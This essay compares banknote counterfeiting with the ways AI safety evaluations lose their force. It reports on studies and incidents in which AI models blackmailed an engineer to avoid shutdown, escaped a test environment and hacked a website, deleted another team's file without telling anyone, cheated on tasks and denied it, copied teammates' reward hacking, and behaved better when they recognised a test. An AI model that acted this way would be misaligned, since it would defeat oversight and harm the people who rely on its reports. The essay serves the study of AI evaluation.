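Better machines at commercial banks could also have lowered the Federal Reserve's figures, even if just as many fakes were circulating, because a fake that a commercial bank catches never reaches the Federal Reserve. The Secret Service's records avoid this problem because they include fakes found anywhere in the country. Passed fakes in those records rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $102 million in 2023, while the value of genuine currency more than quadrupled. If half of all dollars were abroad throughout, fakes fell from roughly $147 to $89 per million dollars in domestic circulation, or by 40 percent.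 Over the same years, the rate of fakes that the Federal Reserve's machines found among $100 notes fell by 82 percent.

The two measures probably differ so much because they cover different fakes. Crude copies seldom reach the Federal Reserve, so its machines mostly detect the better ones, which new security features make harder to produce. Crude fakes succeed because nobody looks at them, so a better watermark doesn't stop them. If so, redesign worked much better against good fakes than against crude ones.

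### How many fake dollars are in circulation

Judson estimates the number of fakes in circulation in two ways. The first assumes that the notes reaching the Federal Reserve are a fair sample of those in use. If 40 percent of the currency is abroad, about $1,120 billion in $100 notes was in the United States in 2023, which gives

$1,120 billion × 7.6 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $8.5 million

in fake $100s. If 80 percent is abroad, the result is $2.8 million. Judson treats these as minimum figures, because shops and banks have already removed many fakes from the sample.

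The second method starts from the $76 million in fake $100s that the Secret Service received in fiscal year 2023 and multiplies it by the average life of a fake in years:

$76 million × 1/12 ≈ $6 million

If counterfeits last three months, the estimated value in circulation is $19 million, and if they last a year, it is $76 million. Judson prefers a life of about a month, because Secret Service investigators find that fakes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions. Judson therefore estimates that one note in 80,000 across all denominations is counterfeit, or about $15 million in total, with an upper limit of one in 40,000, or $30 million.

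The result is sensitive to a small number of long-lived fakes. Suppose that a tenth of the fake $100s, by value, lasted a year, as the good Canadian fakes did, and the rest lasted a month:

$76 million × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/12) ≈ $13 million

That is twice the original figure. Since the best fakes are the ones most likely to last, the one-month average deserves some caution.

A two- or threefold improvement since the mid-2000s seems more believable than the eightfold one implied by comparing Judson's figure with the U.S. Treasury's 2006 estimate of one fake in 10,000 notes. The rate of fakes among $100 notes in the Federal Reserve's machines has fallen by a factor of 2.8 since 2004, and Secret Service finds relative to domestic circulation have fallen by a factor of about 1.7 since 2005. Judson's estimate is also lower because she is now more confident that fakes don't last long, which doesn't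 reflect a drop in the actual number of fakes. She attributes the decline only partly to better notes and public education.

### The euro's second series

Counterfeiters needed time to learn to copy the first euro notes. The ECB recorded only 21,965 fakes in the first half of 2002, just after the launch. By around 2010 the number had reached 387,000 in six months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Number of counterfeit euro notes on decline*. The table compares that period with later ones, doubling the half-year figures for 2010 and 2019. The 2019 figures are from The Brussels Times' *Over 250,000 counterfeit banknotes withdrawn from circulation* (2019), and the 2024 figures from the ECB (2025).

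| | Fakes per year | Genuine notes, billion | ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2010 | 774,000 | 13 | 60 |
| 2019 | 502,000 | 22 | 23 |
| 2024 | 554,000 | 31 | 18 |
| 2025 | 444,000 | 31.3 | 14 |

The number of fakes fell by about a third between 2010 and 2019, the year the ECB completed its second series, and the new notes may well have contributed. But by 2024, with the whole second series in use, the number was about 10 percent higher than in 2019. The ppm rate did not show this increase because the number of genuine notes had grown even faster.

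According to Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*, the fall in euro counterfeits in 2025 reversed a rise that had begun in 2021. The fall came six years after the last new note, so a redesign probably didn't cause it. The ECB's report for 2025 breaks down the fakes by denomination but not by series, so the test that works for Canada can't be done here. A third series wouldn't stop people from accepting the crude fakes that make up most of the total.

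### Cash in drawers

The euro figures show a weakness in ppm as a measure. From around 2010 to 2025 the rate fell by 76 percent, but the number of fakes fell by only 43 percent. If there were still only 13 billion genuine notes, the 444,000 fakes found in 2025 would give a rate of 34 ppm instead of 14. Notes that people store instead of spending lower the rate without making payments any safer. Currency News adds that official counts include notes that people have lost, burnt or taken abroad, which seldom return.

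Canadians seem to be keeping more cash at home too. The average value of notes in circulation rose from $65.1 billion in 2014 to $116.8 billion in 2024. But Canadians used cash for only about one purchase in five in late 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadians are holding more cash in their wallets, Bank of Canada finds* (2025). Felt, Chernesky and Welte's *2024 Methods-of-Payment survey report* (2025) found that cash use had not changed since 2020. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of $20 notes fell by 11 percent, while the number of $100 notes, which are more useful for saving, rose by 14 percent. If Canada had the same number of notes as in 2014, the counterfeiting rate for 2025 would be about 24 ppm, much closer to the Bank's target of 30.

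Rates from sorting machines largely avoid this problem, because hoarded notes don't pass through the machines. But Judson's first method reintroduces it by multiplying the machine rate by all the notes in the country. This method puts the value of fake $100s at $8.3 million in 1996 and $8.5 million in 2023. If hoarded notes are less likely to be fake than the ones people spend, the 2023 figure is too high and the real number of fakes may have fallen.

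Another option is to count fakes per inhabitant. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* (2026) puts the German figure at seven a year for every 10,000 inhabitants. In Canada, with about 41 million people, it was about ten in 2025. Hoarding doesn't distort this measure, but it falls when people pay by card more often, even if each cash payment is as risky as before. A count of fakes per cash payment would be better still, if central banks could estimate the number of payments reliably.

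Canada's improvement since 2004 is too large for any of this to fully explain. That year's 552,700 fakes amounted to about 170 for every 10,000 Canadians, 17 times the 2025 rate.

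## How AI safety evaluations lose their force

An AI safety evaluation can lose its value in four ways, some of which, unlike counterfeiting, don't involve anyone trying to beat the test. The best models may all score so well that the test no longer tells them apart (saturation). Test questions or answers may end up in a model's training data (contamination). A developer may train a model on the behaviour that a test measures, which improves the score but may change little else. Or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

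The clearest evidence on saturation and contamination comes from capability tests, which measure what a model can do. Developers use some of these tests to judge how dangerous a model is. For example, OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework. Training for the test and evaluation awareness matter most in behaviour tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave and record whether it does.

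### Saturation: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test that uses small, game-like environments without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Some weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

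By November several models had nearly perfect scores, though only with some help from the test setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes an adapted setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with the November scores on the standard setup reported by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

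| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

(ARC Prize's results page doesn't label the setup for Claude's 97.7 percent, but the gap from 79 percent suggests an adapted one.)

Four leading models on ARC Prize's results page score between 97.5 and 100 percent, so the test can hardly separate them any more. The standard setup still separates them, and it ranks Claude above GPT-6.2 Astra, reversing their order. Whether a test is saturated can therefore depend on how the tester runs it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out setups built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer.

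ARC Prize keeps some of the environments hidden so that models can't memorise them. The rise in scores is therefore probably mostly real improvement, which secrecy can't prevent.

Saturation is a bigger problem when a test measures a dangerous ability. A low score on a test of hacking skill is reassuring, because a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones. Once the model passes, the test can't show how much further its skill goes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described the hacking test Cybench as "saturated" in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6.

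### Contamination: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. The tasks come from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether a model's fix works. The projects and the programmers' original fixes are public, so a model's training data may have included the answers.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

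OpenAI didn't estimate how much this had raised scores overall. But it had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well. In its written reasoning for one task, though, it drew on the software's release notes, which contained a detail that the task left out.

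The test also had faults that had nothing to do with training data. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. Some checks rejected correct fixes because they didn't use a particular function name, while others required features that the task never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be

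(500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84%

The best models already scored 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's audit implies that the test has an error rate of at least 16 percent. Apparent slowing in progress may therefore have been partly a ceiling in the test. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

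When Epoch runs the test, it cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human solution. These precautions are worth taking because they stop cheating during the test, although they can't remove what a model learned in training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

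A replacement can solve the old test's main problem and still be a poor test. OpenAI recommended replacing the old test with a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the new test's tasks were broken.

### Training for the test: *Teaching Claude Why*

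In 2025 Anthropic published a behaviour test for what it calls agentic misalignment. The test places a model in a fictional dilemma where it has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96 percent of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it.

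In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused the behaviour and which kinds of training really fixed it. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were initially trained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so contamination couldn't explain the results.

They considered three causes. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other kinds of training, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In the test, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act like an AI from science fiction. It misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story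 had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on dilemmas like those in the test. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Million tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
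| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely reduced misbehaviour on the test unless the AI in the examples also explained its values. With enough examples that included these explanations, misbehaviour almost disappeared from the test. But training on dilemmas similar to those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

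The model trained on the advice data did as well on the test with about a 28th of the text, even though the examples were quite different. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice in a chat. This model also did best in an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose from 1 to 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

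Other training carried over too. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

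Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones it trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike those it was trained on. This comparison is less reliable than the experiments with Sonnet 4 because the released models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues used mostly small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

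Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that such training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement about Anthropic's experience and doesn't contradict the finding that some training carries over well.

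There is also evidence that training a model to score better on safety tests can improve its behaviour outside those tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to improve scores on several safety tests at once. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

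Kutasov and colleagues' narrow training used many variations on one type of dilemma, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents had to pass several tests at once, which makes a narrow fix less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues also report the best of many attempts, and they chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Optimizing for a test seems most likely to give misleading results when the test covers a small part of a large problem.

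### Evaluation awareness: Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic ran its existing behaviour tests on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, measured misalignment unexpectedly fell to zero. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. They used steering, which changes the activity inside a model while it runs, to weaken its sense that it was being tested. Some misbehaviour then returned, so the score of zero had depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

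A simple formula shows how much evaluation awareness can distort a result. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises and *r* is how often it misbehaves otherwise, then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − a) × r

If r is 10 percent, a model that recognises 80 percent of tests will misbehave in 2 percent of them. A later model that recognises 98 percent will misbehave in only 0.2 percent, a tenfold improvement in the score, even though it is as likely as the earlier model to misbehave in real use.

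Sonnet 4.5's score is hard to interpret because Anthropic had also trained the model on dilemmas like the ones in the test. Recognising the test and this narrow training could both have lowered the score. The two may be connected, since a model trained on thousands of artificial dilemmas has had many chances to learn to recognise them.

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The method is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results suggest that a low count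 is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model doesn't recognise tests, though neither measures evaluation awareness directly. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity.

### How testers renew their tests

Many testers use a held-out test, which they keep from developers and out of the training data. ARC Prize divides the 135 environments of ARC-AGI-3 into public, semi-private and fully private sets. For ARC Prize's earlier tests, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores only on the semi-private and private sets. OpenAI recommends paying experts to write original tasks, protecting files with passwords, and marking them with a distinctive string of text so that developers can filter them out of training data. But a tester who uses a company's online service has to send the questions to that company's computers, so each use makes a held-out test a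 little less secret.

Another approach is to keep generating new attacks and scenarios. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself. Such a system can produce new attacks whenever a model changes, but it may share blind spots with the people who built it.

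Outside testers are less likely to have the same blind spots and have less reason to hope for a good result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

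Some researchers check the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours for testing whether an audit can find a problem known to exist. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every published ranking of coding models to include audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up version of the test. Epoch AI has started an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

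### A public tracker

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private and tests each new release. It also runs public contests to collect new attacks. In the latest contest, in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get around the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8 percent succeeded.

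One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
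| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This test is far from saturated, since the worst model cheats almost 80 times as often as the best. The spread also shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model. At the low end, though, the test will soon run short of cheating to count. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If there were only one variant per scenario, a model that cheated once in every 1,000 tasks would get through all 125 runs without cheating with a probability of

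0.999¹²⁵ ≈ 0.88

The same model would cheat about 1,000 times in a million real tasks. Gray Swan would need many more runs, or scenarios that tempt models more strongly, to tell this model apart from one that never cheats.

A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone may not hold when it works in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94 percent when the teammate's cheating had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheating, 34 percent of agents cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on new problems, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

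### Two readings of a good score

A model that does well on safety tests may simply behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about future ones. The training that carried over in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments supports this reading, as do the methods that worked on unfamiliar tests in Chen and colleagues' study. But developers can see which failures their tests find, and they may have removed only those.

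An example with invented numbers shows how much the second possibility weakens a test. Suppose that half of all models are safe and that 99 percent of safe models pass. If only 10 percent of unsafe models pass, the chance that a model which passes is safe is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.10) ≈ 91%

If developers then train their models on similar scenarios and 95 percent of unsafe models learn to pass, the chance falls to

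0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The test has become almost worthless, although its questions haven't changed and nearly every model passes.

To tell the explanations apart, a tester has to change something that matters under only one of them. The table shows how much misbehaviour each explanation predicts for a model with a nearly perfect score.

| What the tester observes | The model behaves well | Training removed only the tested failures | The model recognises tests |
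|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios unlike any used in training | Little | Much more | Little, if they still look like tests |
| The original scenarios, with awareness suppressed | Little | Little | Much more |
| Real use | Little | Much more | Much more |

The most useful evidence so far comes from Sonnet 4.5, which scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. That suggests narrow training, and the misbehaviour that returned under steering suggests evaluation awareness as well. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original test and did much better than Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Those later results are better evidence of good behaviour than the zero score, but they aren't conclusive, because Opus 4.5 might have recognised those audits too. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they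 didn't cover.

Observations from real use are the hardest of these to obtain, because nobody sets up the situation or records every outcome. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents show that dangerous behaviour can occur outside fictional scenarios, but to work out how common it is, developers would also need to count the comparable tasks on which nothing went wrong.

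## Whether the banknote record supports refreshing AI safety evaluations on a schedule

Someone who wanted evaluators to treat AI safety tests the way issuers treat banknote designs could argue as follows:

1. Safety tests wear out, as security features do.
2. Planned redesign has kept counterfeiting low.
3. The conditions that made redesign work for banknotes also hold for AI.
4. Evaluators should therefore renew their tests on a schedule.

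Safety tests wear out, and behaviour tests generally take a long time to develop, as Anthropic observes. A result can also go out of date while the test is still good. *Version Drift*, in the newsletter tairc, argues that a result stays useful only while the system in use can be shown to be equivalent to the one tested. That may be a long time for a fixed model doing a fixed job, but a short time for a chatbot whose maker keeps changing it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the extreme case of a model that keeps learning while people use it.

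Planned redesign has a more mixed record. New notes reduced counterfeiting in Canada, but a new design every 15 years would repeatedly have come too late. This is good evidence for having a replacement ready, but not for any particular interval between redesigns.

The comparison has most trouble with the third premise, because AI testers lack several things that issuers take for granted.

### No master copy

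An issuer knows exactly what a genuine note looks like, so its sorting machines can reject a new kind of fake simply because it differs from the real thing. Nobody has a definitive standard of good values to compare a model with. A safety test checks for particular failures, such as blackmail or deleting another team's files, and can miss a failure that its designers never thought of. Replacing the test on schedule doesn't help if the new one checks for the same failures.

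Testers can still improve a test without a complete definition of good behaviour by checking whether it finds faults they have planted in a model. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this with Bloom, a tool that generates behaviour tests automatically. They instructed Claude models to behave oddly in ten different ways and hid the instructions from the AI models that ran and scored the tests. Bloom could tell nine of the ten from ordinary Claude. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, which ordinary Claude did about as often.

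A tester can check a test against any fault that somebody can describe. This is harder for faults that nobody has described, and a fault that comes from training may also be harder to find than one that comes from an instruction.

### Missed failures and what they cost

Banks find most of the fakes that fool a cashier, and the issuer learns about them. If an evaluation misses a model's misbehaviour, the developer may never learn about it. Somebody will probably notice a deleted file, but a user who gets subtly dishonest advice may never find out.

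Computers, however, can keep records that cash can't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. Inside a company, such logs could make undetected AI failures easier to trace than undetected counterfeit notes. They would help much less with misbehaviour on a customer's own computers.

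The cost of a miss is a more serious difference. The Bank of Canada can tolerate up to 30 counterfeits per million notes because each costs somebody $100 at most. Anthropic's policy is concerned with harms as bad as a biological weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Suppose that a test has a 1 percent chance of missing a catastrophic fault in each new model. The chance of at least one miss in 50 models is

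1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Banknote issuers learn from the fakes that get through, but AI testers can't safely learn about catastrophic faults that way. That is no reason to keep a worn-out test, which would miss even more faults. But a low failure rate, which is good enough for banknotes, may not be good enough for the worst AI risks, however often testers renew their tests.

### When the developer writes the test

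Counterfeiters are outsiders. Even the makers of the supernote, who seem to have had equipment like a banknote issuer's, had no say in what American banks checked. An AI developer, by contrast, trains the model, often writes the test, and benefits when the model passes.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look good. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

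A developer has powers over its models that no central bank has over counterfeiters. It can keep a test away from the people who train the model, record every use of the test, look inside the model and cancel a release. Outsiders cannot easily see whether it uses those powers well. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

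A counterfeiter also deceives on purpose, whereas a model can come to pass a test it should fail without anyone intending it. Suppose that a developer trains 100 versions of a model and 20 of them misbehave. The test catches 18 of the 20 and passes all the good ones. If the developer discards the 18, 2 of the remaining 82 versions are bad, or 2.4 percent. Suppose instead that it retrains the 18 until they pass, which fixes 12 but in the other 6 removes only the signs that the test detects. All 100 versions now pass, and 8 of them are bad.

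The share of bad versions has more than tripled, even though the test is no older and no version tried to fool it. Banknote designs become less secure as counterfeiters study them, but this kind of test becomes less reliable each time a developer uses its results to change a model. Testers should therefore track how many times the results have been used this way, as well as the test's age.

Some models may also behave strategically. Conitzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for models that understand their circumstances, and they use game theory to examine what a good result from such a model would prove. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will also pass a new one, unless the new one is harder to tell from real use.

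The third premise therefore holds only in part. Renewing an evaluation should help with failures that people can describe, provided the developer keeps the new test out of training and somebody finds out what the old test missed.

### Months instead of decades

The median interval between security upgrades to a country's banknotes is 13 years. AI models change much faster. METR measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over *m* months it therefore grows by a factor of

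2^(m/3.6)

which is about 3 in six months, 10 in a year and 100 in two years.

This gives a rough way to estimate the life of a capability test. If the hardest tasks in the test take people *R* times as long as the current horizon, the horizon reaches them after

3.6 × log₂ R months

Doubling the length of the test's hardest tasks adds only 3.6 months to its life, so making them eight times as long adds 10.8 months. Longer tasks are also expensive, because METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks to find out how long they take. The best public models have already reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and a task eight times as long would take each person 216 hours, or more than five working weeks.

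The doubling time is fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress on real work may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation implied. This matters a great deal for predicting AI's effect on research but less for how long a test lasts, because most capability tests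 use self-contained tasks with checkable answers, the kind on which models improve fastest.

None of these figures measure how quickly a behaviour test stops being useful. A test for blackmail might stay useful for years if developers never trained on anything like it, or only for weeks if they did.

### A schedule for a six-month test

Suppose that a test stays useful for six months and takes nine months to build. By the rule for banknotes, work on its successor has to start at

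6 − 9 = −3

or three months before the current test comes out. An evaluator who always wants a working test must have an average of 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 successors in development. In practice that means one team working all the time and a second team half the time.

The table shows what happens if the evaluator starts later and does the same with every test after that. Month 0 is when the current test comes out.

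| Work on the successor starts | Successor ready | Gap without a working test | Share of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month −3 | Month 6 | None | 100% |
| Month 0 | Month 9 | 3 months | 67% |
| Month 6, when the test has worn out | Month 15 | 9 months | 40% |

Starting on time creates a problem that banknote designers rarely face. If the evaluator starts the successor in month −3, it will be in use from month 6 to month 12, or 9 to 15 months after work began. At METR's doubling rate, the horizon will by then be about 6 to 18 times as long. The evaluator therefore has to set the difficulty for models that nobody has built yet, and a test that is too hard for those models will distinguish between them as poorly as one that is too easy.

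The assumed numbers are close to METR's own experience. METR (2026) reported in February that most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less. It had introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on January 29, but warned that even this one had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and that it was already working on harder ones. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

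The update with much longer tasks came out on November 20. By then METR had gone more than six months without a reliable measurement of the strongest models, even though it had started work on the replacement at least nine months earlier. The 1.1 suite lasted just over three months before the warning, but it mostly extended older tasks, so a completely new suite might have lasted longer.

Automation could shorten the time needed to build new evaluations. The Bloom tool has an AI agent study a researcher's description of the behaviour to be measured, and the next stage invents scenarios that might provoke it. An agent then acts out each scenario with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues produced tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts,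 with a correlation of 0.86.

AI can apparently produce fresh scenarios much faster than good ideas for a test. Bloom starts from a behaviour that a person has chosen. METR gave models the harder job of designing new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. An evaluator could wait until a test had almost worn out if building a new one took a week, but finding a good idea for it may take longer.

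Banknote issuers distinguish between upgrading a series and introducing a new one. Evaluators could similarly generate new scenarios for every model they test, and reserve long development periods for new kinds of test. New scenarios would help if questions had leaked, but probably not if a model recognises the style of the tests or has trained on the same kind of dilemma.

### What the rules already require

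In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires those who do to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They repeat it before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Between full assessments they run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power used in training, stage of development or user access. The law firm BCLP says the assessment is required at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is doubt about the developer's safety framework. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

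California's law SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to review their safety frameworks once a year and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets developers choose which tests to run. Anthropic's policy is to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz.

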